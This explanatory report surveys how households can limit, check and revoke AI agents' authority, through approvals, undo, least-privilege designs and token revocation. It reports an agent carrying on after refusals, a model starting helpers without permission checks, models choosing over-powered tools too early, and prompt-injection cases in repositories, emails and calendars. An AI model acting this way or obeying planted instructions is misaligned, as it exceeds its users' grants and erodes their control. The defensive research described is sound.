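The prompt also needs to make clear what a refusal covers. Agents often look for another way to finish a task after the user denies a request. After one practitioner refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and carried on, and the practitioner could not tell whether it was still respecting those refusals. A parent who stops an agent from emailing the family's holiday dates to a stranger probably doesn't want it to send them by text instead. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users choose between refusing one action and ruling out the whole approach.

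### Fewer, better-timed questions

An agent can ask for approval of several actions at once, either before it starts or after it has prepared the results. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes but only 3% of individual requests, which suggests that people think more about plans than about single steps. These figures do not measure safety, because a plan gives people more to disagree with and a rejection may only mean that they want something changed.

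Approving a plan in advance suits a household job with many steps, such as preparing the house for a holiday. The family could approve a list that includes lowering the heating and pausing a delivery. However, the agent may later read something that changes what it does. Unless the app restricted the agent to the approved list, the approval would protect the family only from a bad plan, not from actions outside the plan.

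Checking during a task also has advantages over checking only at the end. An early mistake can spoil everything that follows, so finding it sooner saves work. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches with 48 people who monitored agents and repaired their mistakes. People finished 13.54% sooner on average when they checked during the task, and 81% preferred it.

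That experiment measured how quickly people repaired errors, not whether they stopped an agent from overstepping its authority. If an agent puts the wrong ingredients in a shopping basket, someone can correct the mistake at any time before paying. But someone has to check a payment or a message just before the agent sends it.

### Delay, undo and narrower rules

If people often approve actions they should refuse, a household can depend less on those approvals by making mistakes easier to reverse. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate until the user accepts them. The agent can see what each command changed and undo it if something went wrong. At the end, the user reviews all the changes together and can discard them.

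They tested it on 11 tasks in which a command did hidden damage. In eight, the agent noticed the damage and undid it. In the other three it did not, but the changes were still waiting for the user's review. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before, about 99%, and needed less input from the user. The tests did not measure how carefully a tired person would read the final list.

Many household actions could work in a similar way. An agent could save messages as drafts, move files to a recycle bin or prepare a new heating schedule without switching it on. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends drafts, trial runs and recycle bins for agents that operate computers. But undoing an action cannot take back information a stranger has already seen, such as an alarm code, so the system that Zhong and colleagues built still asks for confirmation before the agent reads sensitive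 files.

With a cancellation delay, the agent waits before acting and goes ahead unless the user cancels. Yan suggests a short countdown for reversible actions, and Nassi and colleagues proposed a countdown for home devices, but none of them tested the idea.

If nobody responds, a countdown lets the action go ahead, whereas a confirmation prompt prevents it. A countdown makes sense for turning down the heating, because the family can turn it up again. It would be a poor safeguard for opening a window at night, when everyone is asleep. The delay also has to be long enough for someone to notice. Ten seconds may be enough for a person watching the screen, but not for someone whose phone is in another room.

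An agent that controls a computer's screen might be able to click the approval button itself, especially if a prompt injection includes that instruction. Requiring confirmation on a second device, for example before erasing a phone, prevents this but doesn't make the owner more careful. Neither Yan nor Hossain and colleagues tested this kind of confirmation.

The agent's app could also learn from repeated approvals. Yan suggests that if someone keeps approving messages to the same person, the app could offer a rule that allows messages to that person but still requires approval for everyone else. This would reduce prompts without allowing all messages, but Yan has not tested it with users. Yan cites one related test, by Brigham and colleagues, in which a program turned single decisions into broader rules for simulated users. A rule that suited one case did not always fit a later one.

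The app may wrongly treat approvals given out of fatigue as a preference. Salerno and colleagues warn that people may approve the same request repeatedly because they are in a hurry or have stopped reading. If ten careless approvals produce a permanent rule, the app stops asking, and the household has no chance to notice the eleventh request.

People who write their own rules to avoid prompts often make them very broad. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule allowing some commands without a prompt, according to Anthropic. Nearly all of them had a rule that allowed any command, or effectively any command. An app could suggest much narrower rules based on its record of exactly what the user has approved. For example, it could offer to let the agent message the user's grandmother about arrival times without asking, but still require approval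 for any other message to her.

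## How narrow can an agent's permissions be before it stops being useful?

A household that lets an agent message a grandmother about arrival times, but requires it to ask before sending any other message, is applying least privilege by giving the agent only the permissions its job requires. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) credits Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder with formalising the principle in 1975. An agent that misreads a request or follows a prompt injection can't misuse a permission it doesn't have, so least privilege limits harm whatever the cause.

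Employers rarely apply the principle strictly even to people. A new employee's account usually gives access to everything the role might need, because working out permissions for each task would take too long. Noyan argues that this excuse is weaker for agents. Their tasks arrive as text, so software can read each task and decide which permissions it requires.

Nobody can list in advance everything a job such as "look after the heating" will involve. If the permissions are too narrow, the agent keeps failing or asking for more, and the family may give up and grant it everything.

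### Five ways to limit an agent

A household can apply least privilege to an agent in five ways:

- **Visible tools.** If the agent's list contains no tool for the locks, the model cannot call one.
- **Permitted calls.** The agent may have a tool for the front door but be able only to lock it.
- **Permitted arguments.** Arguments are the values the agent fills in. It might be able to set the hall thermostat, but only between 15 and 21 degrees.
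- **Returned data.** The home system can tell the agent that somebody is home without saying who, or where their phones are.
- **Inheritance by helpers.** Some agents start other agents to do part of a job. A helper that only reads the temperature log does not need permission to change the heating.

Hiding a tool from the agent is the easiest limit for a family to understand, but it removes everything useful the tool does. Limits on arguments and data take more work to set up but keep more of the tool's usefulness. They are also the only limits that help with a tool the agent needs, such as the thermostat.

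The helpers an agent starts are easy to overlook. In very rare cases, Claude Mythos 5.1 started them without permission checks. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a safer arrangement for programming agents. The system limits authority for the whole task before the agent reads any files, so an instruction planted in a file can't raise the limit. Every helper's authority must also stay within it.

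### How platforms grant too much

Even a careful user can grant too much access if the platform offers only broad permissions. *Beware of the App!* (2019) reports that Fernandes and colleagues analysed 499 apps for Samsung's SmartThings in 2016 and found that 55% had more permission than they needed, largely because of flaws in the platform's design.

*Cross-App Interference Threats in Smart Homes* (2018) reports that SmartThings divided permissions too coarsely and tied apps too loosely to the devices they used. *Tyche* (2018) explains that some apps automatically got permissions their developers hadn't requested. An app could lock or unlock a door without the permission the documentation said it needed, according to *A Study of Data Store-based Home Automation* (2018). A household could therefore have read every permission request without learning that the app could unlock the door.

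Agents can also be given more access than a task needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of an agent connected to GitHub, where programmers keep their code in collections called repositories. One common type of access token, with a scope called "repo", gives the agent about 40 tools that work in every repository the user can reach, and 16 of those tools can make changes. To summarise the open problem reports in one repository, the agent needs only two tools, both read-only.

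In one reported attack, an instruction planted in a public repository led an agent to copy its user's private repositories and publish them. A token limited to reading that public repository would have prevented this. But the user's next task might be to fix code, which requires write permission, and the task after that might involve another repository. A broad token is tempting because it works for all these tasks.

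Well-known agents have also asked for too much access. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) compared the permissions that ChatGPT and Claude requested for outside services with those their tools needed, and found six connections that requested too much. ChatGPT's Gmail connection could use 50 Gmail functions but needed only 32. It could change and delete emails, although ChatGPT presented it as read-only. ChatGPT's Google Calendar connection could use 12 functions but needed only five. At the time, users had to accept the whole request or do without the connection. The companies may have changed these connections since.

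An agent can lose excess permissions without becoming less useful. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 skills, packages of instructions that teach an agent a new job, and confirmed that 6,590 of them (about 10%) could take actions beyond the user's task. Adding restrictions reduced such actions by 88.56%, and the legitimate tasks still finished.

### AC4A: permissions for particular things

Most permission systems for agents limit which tools an agent can use. AC4A, short for Access Control for Agents, limits which things it can reach, whatever tool it uses. Sharma and Grossman (2026), in *AC4A*, describe the process, which for a calendar has four steps:

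1. The calendar's developer arranges its contents as a tree, with months inside years and days inside months.
2. The user grants a permission made up of a place in the tree and an action, such as reading June 2026. This covers every day in June, but not July, and does not allow the agent to add events.
3. When the agent makes a call, AC4A intercepts it. A function written by the developer works out from the actual dates which permissions the call requires.
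4. AC4A subtracts what the user has granted from what the call requires. If nothing is left over, the call goes ahead. Otherwise AC4A blocks it and shows the user what is missing.

The same permissions apply if the agent uses the calendar's website. AC4A hides the forbidden parts of the page before the agent sees it. However, any part the rules do not mention stays visible, so an incomplete set of rules exposes too much.

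Sharma and Grossman demonstrated AC4A on a game of tic-tac-toe and a flight booking that involved Outlook Calendar, Expedia and a payment wallet. With permission to read June's calendar entries, the agent could not read July's or create an event on 29 June. It could search for flights, but it needed the user's permission to book a particular flight and then a separate permission to read the credit card. The researchers triggered the forbidden requests on purpose to show that AC4A blocks them. They did not measure how many real attacks it stops, how many tasks agents complete under it, or how long people take to set the permissions.

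AC4A also cannot yet compare amounts. To allow purchases under $200, a developer would have to define them as a separate type in the tree. A heating range of 15 to 21 degrees would presumably need its own type too. A permission can still be broader than the task. If a user lets the agent change an event on Tuesday, the agent can also delete a different event that day.

### MiniScope: computing the smallest set

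With AC4A, somebody has to decide which permissions to grant. MiniScope, the system built by Zhu and colleagues, calculates them from what the agent plans to do:

1. MiniScope takes from each service's public documentation a list of the calls that every scope permits. If one scope permits everything another does and more, it counts as broader.
2. The agent submits a plan of the calls it wants to make.
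3. A solver finds the cheapest set of scopes that covers the plan.
4. If the set includes anything new, the user can allow it once, for the session or always, or refuse it.
5. Ordinary code checks each call against the granted scopes and forwards it with the user's real credentials, which the agent never receives.

The third step is an optimisation problem. For each scope *v*, the solver sets *x*ᵥ to 1 if it selects the scope and 0 if it does not, and then minimises:

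Σ cost(*v*) · *x*ᵥ

Each call in the plan must fall under at least one selected scope. The penalty for selecting a scope is the number of calls it permits.

Picking the narrowest scope for each call separately can give a worse result than considering the calls together. Suppose an agent needs to read the temperature and check a window. A "climate" scope permits three calls, including the temperature reading. A "home status" scope permits four, including both readings, and no other scope covers the window. Picking separately selects both scopes, whose call counts add up to seven, while the solver selects only "home status", with four. Such overlaps are common. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 calls are available through more than one route.

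Which scope is "smallest" still depends on how the system counts. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that Zhu and colleagues do not discuss whether there is only one best answer. Counting calls also ignores what they do. A scope that can only unlock the front door would count as smaller than one with five ways to read the temperature. The solver accepts other measures, and a home version would need one based on consequences.

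Zhu and colleagues compared MiniScope's solver with language models asked to choose the scopes. The commercial models found the smallest set of scopes 70–83% of the time, and the open models 20–34%. MiniScope made tasks take only 1–6% longer. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, the user had to confirm 18–60% of requests, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. The researchers did not measure how many attacks MiniScope stopped or how many tasks agents completed, and a language model wrote the test requests.

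The MiniScope paper shows how the system could stop an attack. In its example, a user asks the agent to reply to an email that contains a planted instruction to delete the email afterwards. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, MiniScope requests permission to delete, and the user refuses. This protects only people who refuse, and Yan's participants approved many requests they should have refused. MiniScope also can't stop an attack that stays within a granted scope. For example, an agent with permission to send email can send it to anyone.

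### Elastic least privilege: permissions that widen and shrink

The MCP standard recommends that agents start with minimal scopes and request more when they need them. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose controlling that growth through what they call elastic least privilege. The agent always holds a small baseline of permissions. It can borrow others from a wider set that its owner has approved in advance, but it may never hold certain combinations. Each borrowed permission expires, for instance after 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing.

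Borrowing uses up a budget that refills over time. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa calculate the cost per minute as:

*s* × Σ (*h* × *w*)

Here *w* is the power of each borrowed permission, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for admin rights. The factor *h* starts at 1 and rises if the agent keeps making requests. The factor *s* rises as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination:

*s* = 1 / (1 − φ)

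φ is the fraction of the combination already present. In their example, the forbidden combination has three parts: text from untrusted sources, sensitive data, and a way to send information out or change something. With one part present, *s* is 1.5, and with two it is 3. The system refuses the third part at any price.

They illustrate this with an agent that has to repair code. Permission to read the code uses 1.5 units a minute, and permission to both read and write uses 12. If the agent reads for six minutes, requests write access once it understands the fault, and returns both permissions six minutes later, it uses 93 units. If it holds both permissions for 20 minutes from the start, it uses 240. An agent looking for a heating fault could likewise read the log first and request permission to change a setting only when it knew which one.

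In a simulated attack, the budget slowed a misled agent, but the agent still borrowed access to eight private repositories before the budget ran out. It could not publish them because that would have completed the forbidden combination. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa chose the numbers to illustrate the idea, and nobody has yet tested the whole system. They acknowledge that a budget limits how much access an agent has and for how long, which is different from limiting harm, since a secret can leak in seconds.

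A separate experiment tested one part of the idea, showing the agent how powerful each tool is. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, gave eight models 544 tasks. Each task came with three ordinary tools and three needlessly powerful ones, any of which could do the job. The first call to each ordinary tool failed with a temporary error, but a second call would have worked.

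The labels helped the model Qwen3.5-397B most. Without them, it used a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones in 38.4% of tasks. This fell to 19.1% with labels, and to 2.9% with labels plus an instruction to use the least power necessary. Labels alone mostly delayed the use of powerful tools, because the model tried each ordinary tool once and then used a powerful one anyway. With both labels and the instruction, it finished 51.1% of tasks without using a powerful tool, up from 18.8%. That was the largest improvement of any model, but nearly half of the tasks were still either unfinished or finished with more power than they required.

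The table compares the evidence for the three designs.

| Design | Security | Task success | User effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC4A | Blocked the forbidden requests in two demonstrations | No measurement | No measurement |
| MiniScope | Chose smaller permission sets than language models did; no test of how many attacks it stops | No measurement; tasks took 1–6% longer | Confirmation on 18–60% of simulated requests |
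| Elastic least privilege | One illustrative simulation | No measurement of the whole design; with labels and an instruction alone, safe completion rose to 51.1% in the best case | No measurement |

These designs show that fine-grained permissions are technically possible. None was tested with ordinary people doing their own tasks, so they don't show how much usefulness a household would lose by adopting them.

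### Why the check belongs outside the model

All three designs use at least some deterministic enforcement, in which ordinary code checks an action and gives the same answer every time. The alternative is to rely on a model's judgement, either by instructing the agent to behave or by having another model review its actions.

Instructions are the weaker of these, because the agent reads them along with all its other text. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined four popular agents, including OpenClaw, which can connect to Google Home. All four kept security guidance in files that the model reads, and text it reads later can override that guidance. They also mixed trusted and untrusted material in the same working memory. In each agent, the check on which files it could open ran with the same privileges as the part that processed incoming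 text, so an attacker who took over one could interfere with the other.

A limit in the home system, such as Google Home MCP's block on unlocking doors, does not depend on what the agent has read. If a fixed rule is wrong, it will be wrong every time, but a household can test it once and expect the same result later.

Many systems combine code and a model, and the model can be the weak part. Yan, whose user study is described earlier, also built a program that sits between an agent and its tools. A language model reads each tool's name, description and expected inputs, and labels the tool by its consequences, such as spending money or deleting something. Ordinary code then applies the user's rule for that label. The code reliably enforces "never delete", but only on tools the model has labelled as deleting.

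On 100 tools the model had not seen before, its label for the main action matched people's label 90.0% of the time. It got every action label right for 69.0% of the tools. Yan chose difficult tools, so the model would probably do better on an ordinary set. When the program is unsure, it asks the user. The danger is a confident mistake, because the rule won't apply to a deletion tool that the model labels as harmless. The labels also describe the tool rather than each call, so a message to a grandmother and a public post could get the same label.

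A tool's maker writes its description and might word it to mislead the model. Yan did not test this. The classifier therefore cannot serve as the boundary by itself, but it could draft the labels. A household with 30 tools could review and correct those labels once, then let the code enforce the corrected list. It would need to repeat the review whenever a tool was added or changed.

Michael and Roesner looked for systems that avoid such compromises. Besides the five commercial products, they reviewed 21 research proposals that let users set permissions for agents. Three aims recurred in the proposals:

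- low effort for the user, for example by accepting rules in everyday language (12 proposals)
- formal specification, meaning that rules have a precisely defined structure and meaning (11)
- deterministic enforcement (12)

No proposal fully combined low effort, deterministic enforcement and formal rules. Of the 12 that required little effort, five had deterministic enforcement and two had formal rules, but none had both. This is partly because the aims conflict. An instruction like "don't let it do anything risky with the heating" is easy to write, but a model has to interpret it before code can enforce it, while a precise rule takes longer to write.

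AC4A, which was among the closest, can turn everyday language into permissions that the user then checks. But Michael and Roesner did not count its enforcement as deterministic, because it relies on other developers' functions, which might use AI. MiniScope has formal rules and deterministic enforcement, but they did not class it as low in effort. None of the 21 proposals included a mathematical proof that its enforcement code works correctly.

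Commercial agents rarely pursued any of the three aims, and some offered broad settings with few options in between. Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, let users turn on an automatic reviewer, but only for every tool in a session, so a user could not have it review file changes while personally approving emails.

### Permissions for a heating and lighting agent

Suppose a family wants an agent to save energy by managing the heating and lights. The family could grant it only the following permissions.

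| The agent may | Limit |
|---|---|
| Read temperatures | Current readings from indoor sensors |
| Check whether anyone is home | Yes or no, without names or locations |
| Set the heating | Three thermostats, from 15 to 21 degrees |
| Switch and dim lights | Living room, kitchen and hall |
| Read the weather forecast and electricity price | Numbers only |

The agent can still do most of the job. It can turn the heating down when everyone goes out, warm the living room before the electricity price rises, and switch off lights that someone has left on.

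It can't do several things that the family might reasonably want:

- Heat a bedroom to 23 degrees for a grandparent who feels the cold. Someone has to turn the dial.
- Warm the house before the family returns from holiday, because it cannot read the calendar. Someone has to tell it the time.
- Find out why a sensor has been unreliable since last week, because it sees no history or logs.
- Write an automation that would keep working without it.
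- Switch on the porch light for a visitor.

Most of these are occasional jobs, so the family can do them by hand or grant a temporary permission. For the faulty sensor, an hour of read-only access to the logs would be enough. If the grandparent moves in, the family can raise the limit for that bedroom.

The agent may still make a mistake within a year, but most of its mistakes would do little harm. The worst outcomes are now a wasted day of heating, a chilly house or a dark hall. A dark hall could be dangerous for someone on the stairs, so a family with a frail relative might keep the hall light out of the agent's control.

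Some of these limits are available now, for example through Home Assistant's Device control setting. The temperature range would have to come from the thermostat or from a rule in the home system, not from the agent's written instructions.

### What happens when a task changes

The family's list works because heating is repetitive. Opponents of narrow permissions can point out that people also want agents for less predictable jobs, and that an agent that keeps stopping to ask permission does little on its own.

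Noyan measured how often this happens in an imaginary company. A small language model predicted from each office task's description which of 15 permissions the task would require. It withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of 100 test tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 11%, but it granted an unnecessary permission in 42% of tasks, compared with 23% for the small model. Noyan had decided in advance that a usable system should withhold necessary permissions in fewer than 10% of tasks, and that at least 90% of the permissions it grants should be necessary. Neither model met that standard at any of the settings tested.

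The reduction in risk was still large. Limiting permissions by department cut exposure, weighted by the risk of each permission, by 27.9% compared with an agent that had every permission. Adding the predictions for each task raised the reduction to 84.4%, though this somewhat overstates the benefit because it also counts permissions that the model removed by mistake.

A failure rate of one task in five would be intolerable if each failure were final, but it is easier to accept if the agent can ask for the missing permission and carry on. Asking also works better in a home than in an office, because many household jobs can wait until someone answers. The family should include jobs that cannot wait, such as keeping the pipes from freezing, in the standing permissions.

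But an agent that asks for more power does not always need it. In the experiment by Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, two smaller models used a powerful tool in 6% to 8% of tasks when nothing went wrong. When the ordinary tools failed at first, the models turned to a powerful tool too early in 57% to 63% of tasks, even though retrying would have worked. A home agent might request admin rights because the thermostat was slow to respond. The home system could pass on such a request only after the agent has retried.

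Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the opposite problem. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, reported the errors and stopped, so it completed only 19.9% of tasks. An instruction to prefer the least powerful tools but also to try again raised this to 32.0% without giving the agent any more authority. Newer models may behave differently, but before granting more authority to an agent that keeps failing, a household should check whether the agent gives up too early.

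If an agent keeps requesting the same permission for good reasons, the family can make that permission permanent. Elastic least privilege includes a review in which the system suggests adding a permission that the agent has borrowed in many recent tasks and removing one it has not used, and the owner decides. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa note that frequent use shows that the agent needs a permission but does not show that it is safe for the agent to hold it all the time.

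### When harmless permissions combine

A family could have good reasons for approving each permission and still end up with a dangerous agent. Knowing whether anyone is home is harmless if the agent can only adjust the heating, and sending email is harmless if it knows nothing private, but an agent with both permissions could tell a stranger that the house is empty.

Parisel (2026) argues in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* that reviewing permissions one at a time misses risky combinations of permissions, and that these combinations can also arise between agents. Suppose one agent reads email and adds events to the family calendar, and another reads the calendar and controls the windows. Neither agent can both read email and control the windows, but an instruction that a stranger plants in an email could end up in a calendar event and reach the second agent.

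Parisel draws a link between two agents if their combined reach is large enough to matter and either they can communicate directly or one can write something the other reads. Parisel then examines what the linked agents could do together. The method is a theory for companies, illustrated with an example, but a household with two or three agents could draw the same diagram on paper.

The risk from permitted actions can also build up over time. A month of readings from the hall light shows when the family is usually out, even though a single reading reveals very little. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) identifies limiting this accumulation as one of the main unsolved problems in controlling agents. The heating agent's list reduces the risk by giving it only current readings, although an agent that keeps its own notes could still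 build up a history.

Banning dangerous combinations can make an agent less useful. Noyan tested such bans on the imaginary company's departments, without the model that predicted permissions for each task. In three of them, the bans removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the exposure but blocked 6% to 31% of legitimate tasks. When the predictions were in use, the bans added no measurable protection.

Removing one permission before granting another also isn't enough, because the agent may remember what it has read. Under elastic least privilege, sensitive data therefore counts as present until the session ends and the system discards the agent's working memory. An agent that had looked at camera footage and an email from a stranger could not send a message in the same session, even if it no longer had access to the camera.

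The three-part combination from elastic least privilege is a useful test for the heating agent. The agent knows when the house is empty, which is sensitive data, and it can change things because it controls devices. It should therefore not read text that strangers can write, which rules out calendar access. The calendar attack on Gemini worked because one assistant had all three parts.

The family can still have a warm house when it returns from holiday. The home system could read the return time from the calendar and pass the agent only that time, not the event's title or description. A stranger who added a false event could make the agent heat an empty house, but could not give it instructions. If the family also wants help with email, it can use a separate agent that has no access to the home and cannot write anything the heating agent reads.

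## Can a household take authority back?

Even a narrow permission can outlast a family's need for it. The family may switch to another agent, finish the job it needed help with, or find that the agent has been emailing the wrong person. Revocation means withdrawing a permission so that it no longer works. But someone who tells an agent to stop may want any of four things, and achieving one doesn't achieve the others.

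| What the user wants | What usually achieves it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Halt the current task | The stop button in the agent's app | The permission, so the agent can start again |
| Revoke a permission | Removing the connection in the account that granted it | Copied data and everything the agent has already done |
| Recover copied data | Usually nothing, though changing a leaked code makes the copy useless | The copy |
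| Undo an effect | Someone reversing it, if that is possible | The permission that allowed it |

Suppose an agent preparing the house for a holiday opens the windows to air the rooms and emails the alarm code to the wrong Maria. If the family presses stop, the windows stay open. Revoking the agent's access to the windows also leaves them open and prevents the agent from closing them. The family can't get the alarm code back from a stranger, so it has to set a new one, but that doesn't stop the agent from sending more email. Some effects can't be undone by the time the family acts, such as a remote wipe of a phone with no backup.

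### Two tokens, two lifetimes

An agent that connects to an account through OAuth often receives two tokens. The access token lets the agent use the account but usually expires quickly. The refresh token lasts longer, and the agent uses it to get new access tokens without asking the user again.

Revoking an agent's access does not always stop it immediately. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013), the standard procedure, requires services that follow it to be able to revoke refresh tokens, which agents use to get new access tokens. It only recommends that services can revoke the access tokens themselves. Some services look up each access token in a central record, so they can reject a revoked one at once. Others issue tokens that contain everything needed to check them. These are faster to check, but a revoked agent may be able to keep working until its last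 access token expires. Even with a central record, the revocation may reach some of a company's servers later than others.

The delay depends on the service. Google Cloud's *Antipattern*, a guide for developers, suggests lifetimes of about 30 minutes for access tokens and 24 hours for refresh tokens. With those settings, an agent that loses its permission at noon might keep working until 12:30. That matters little if the agent controls a lamp, but an agent with access to email could forward many messages in that time.

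Many refresh tokens last much longer than a day. The OAuth standard sets no limit and calls them "typically long-lasting", as Watson (2026) notes in *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration*. According to Unified.to, a software company, a Google refresh token can stop working if the user revokes it, if nobody uses it for six months, or if the user changes their password and the token covers Gmail. Changing a Google password may therefore not disconnect an agent that controls only the home, although many people would try that first.

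Households that use Google Home MCP have to set up their own Google Cloud project, so another of Google's rules could affect them. If a project is open to outside users but still in testing mode, its refresh tokens generally expire after seven days. Publishing the project, which is part of the setup Constantin describes, removes that limit. A family that only wants to try an agent for a week might do better to leave the project in testing, if the connection works that way.

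The Long-Lived Access Token that Bhutani created in Home Assistant is different because it is a single long-lasting token that works without any others. Deleting it from the Claude app's settings file would stop Claude from using it there, but any other copy would still work. To revoke it, the owner has to delete it in Home Assistant.

### How access survives

Even if a service rejects a revoked token immediately, the agent may have another way in. It may have read a password in an email or found an administrator's token in a file. It may also have created a user account with its own login.

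An automation the agent wrote needs no token, because the home system runs it. If an agent wrote a rule that opens the bedroom window every morning, the window will keep opening after the family disconnects the agent. This is useful when the family wants to keep the rule, but the family has to check the automations as well as the connections.

Permissions can also overlap. Sharma and Grossman describe how this happens in AC4A, their system for limiting what an agent can reach. If a user lets an agent read October 2026 in a calendar and later lets it read all of 2026, AC4A keeps both permissions. Deleting the October permission then changes nothing, because the one for the year still covers that month. AC4A warns about the overlap only if the user grants the year first and then tries to add October, so otherwise the user has to keep track of it.

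A home has the same problem if an agent has one permission for the hall thermostat and another for all heating, because deleting the first still leaves the agent able to control the thermostat. After deleting a permission, the family should check what the agent can still do, not just whether the permission has gone from the list. AC4A's log helps because it records which permission allowed each action.

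In one of AC4A's modes, a language model creates any permission the agent lacks, and the agent then tries again. This mode would presumably restore a permission that the user had just deleted. Sharma and Grossman warn that it is not secure.

### What agent products allow

Few designers of permission systems for agents have paid much attention to revocation. Of the 21 research proposals that Michael and Roesner reviewed, only six clearly let users change or revoke permissions later. MiniScope and one other allow changes only between sessions, so users can't revoke a permission if an agent goes wrong during a long session. Two further proposals learn rules from the user's decisions but provide no way to undo them.

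Commercial agents did better overall, since most let users change their settings over time. One exception was ChatGPT's agent mode, which had no permission settings to change. Another was Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for working with files on a computer. When Michael and Roesner tested it in late May and early June 2026, users could not withdraw its permission to read or delete files in a folder. A new session started without the permission, but older sessions stayed in the app's history and still had the permission when reopened. As far as the researchers could tell, the only permanent ways to remove it were to change the computer's own settings, where those allowed it, or to uninstall the app.

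Anthropic may have changed Cowork since then. A household can check by reopening an old session and asking Cowork to list the files in a folder it once had access to. If Cowork can still list them, the household should remove the app's access in the computer's settings.

Other agents may have similar problems. Michael and Roesner cite a survey of 18 web agents by Zhang and Wang, who found that some options for revoking access were missing or deceptive.

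### Locks that missed the message

Revoking access to home devices was a problem long before language models could operate them. *Smart Locks* (Ho, Leung and colleagues, 2016) tested five locks that let owners issue digital keys to guests and cancel them later. Four had no internet connection of their own and relied on users' phones to relay messages from the manufacturer. The study found a way to evade revocation on all four.

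When an owner revoked a guest's access to a Danalock, for example, the manufacturer's server sent the cancellation to the guest's phone, which was supposed to relay it to the lock. A guest could block the message by switching the phone to airplane mode, and could then still open the door. The cancellation did not reach the lock even when the owner later used it with another phone. Danalock's app and website still showed the revocation as successful, and the guest's later visits did not appear in the log.

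Former guests could also evade revocation on the Kevo and the Okidokeys, although on the Okidokeys they sometimes had only a short time to do so. On the August lock, the method worked only for someone who had stolen an authorised phone. The fifth lock, Lockitron, avoided the problem by checking every request with the manufacturer's server over its own Wi-Fi connection, but a server failure could lock out people entitled to enter.

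Ho and colleagues proposed a compromise. Whenever anyone used the lock with a connected phone, the phone would deliver the latest list of permitted users, signed by the server so that nobody could alter it. Without a connection, the lock would use the last list it had. A former guest could then get in only until an honest user next opened the door, which in most homes would be later the same day.

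These results are ten years old, and the manufacturers may well have fixed the locks. The trade-off remains for any device that has to work without the internet, because it cannot receive a revocation while it is offline. The Danalock result is also a good reason to test the device itself instead of trusting a message that access has ended.

A lock may also store codes that aren't on the manufacturer's servers. Zhou, Guan and colleagues (2022) give the Kwikset Aura as an example. This protects the codes if someone breaks into the servers, but it presumably means that removing a user from the online account may leave that person's door code working. If an agent has seen a door code, the family should change the code at the lock.

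### Access passed from one company to another

Many homes connect their devices through a chain of companies. A family may link its Philips Hue lights to SmartThings, link SmartThings to Google Home, and connect an agent to Google Home. Revoking access works only if every company in the chain that still holds access honors the revocation.

In *Shattered Chain of Trust*, Yuan, Jia and colleagues (2020) built a partly automatic tool to check how device makers' online services pass access to one another. They found that each company had designed its own method because no common standard suited home devices. People who once had legitimate access, such as former employees and Airbnb guests, could exploit flaws in these methods to operate locks and other devices. The team examined ten services, including Google Home, SmartThings and Philips Hue, and found five serious vulnerabilities (Yuan, 2021,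 *How I Can Unlock Your Smart Door*).

SmartThings fixed three flaws, and Philips Hue confirmed that it was not fully enforcing revocation and promised an update, according to the team's page *Response from SmartThings on Flaw 1 (Device ID disclosure)*. But the chains have become longer as agents join them. Disconnecting an agent from Google Home will not remove any second connection it has directly to the lights, so a household needs to check the device makers' accounts as well as the one it normally uses.

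### Connections that nobody reviews

People can revoke only the access they remember granting. *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts* (Balash, Wu and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 432 Google users about apps from other companies that could use their accounts. In a second survey, 214 returning participants installed a browser extension that read the list of connected apps from their Google account.

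About two thirds of the 214 people had given at least one such app access, and those who had done so had six such apps on average. The apps had had access for an average of 285 days, and the longest for almost seven years. People often did not remember giving access. Of the 95 who returned for the second survey after answering "no" or "unsure" when asked whether they had ever given an app access, 52 had given it.

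About 80% of those with connected apps said they rarely or never reviewed them. Once they saw the list, 43% wanted to remove at least one. Several had deleted an app from their phone and were surprised that it could still use their Google account. Someone who deletes an agent's app could easily make the same mistake of thinking that this ends its access.

The participants were mostly young and recruited online, and what they said they would remove may not match what they later removed. Google's page has probably changed too. But the results fit those from studies of phone permissions, which people also seldom went back to check. An agent may be even easier to forget, because it can work for months without anyone opening its app.

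### Should permissions expire by default?

The system can automatically end permissions that people don't review. Android already withdraws permissions from unused apps, and Balash and colleagues suggest a similar rule for connected accounts. In their study, people who had used an app in the past month had about six times the odds of wanting to keep its access. The time since they had connected it made no reliable difference. Lack of recent use is therefore a better sign than the age of the connection that someone no longer wants an app to have access.

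Google's six-month rule works less well for agents, because it is unclear what counts as use. An agent that checks the door sensors every few minutes uses its token constantly, so the rule would never disconnect it, even if the family had forgotten it existed. If the rule counted only the times someone opened the app, it might cut off a heating agent that worked so well that nobody needed to open the app.

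A fixed end date avoids this problem. Watson proposes combining the two kinds of limit and telling the app when each will run out. In Watson's example, a user grants access for ten days, and the app must exchange its refresh token at least every seven. An app that exchanges its token on day seven gets only three more days, because the user's limit comes first. It loses access early if it waits until day eight. The proposal is still a draft and is mainly meant to let apps warn users before access ends. Watson expects unplanned interruptions to be worst for apps that run in the background, as a home agent does most of the time.

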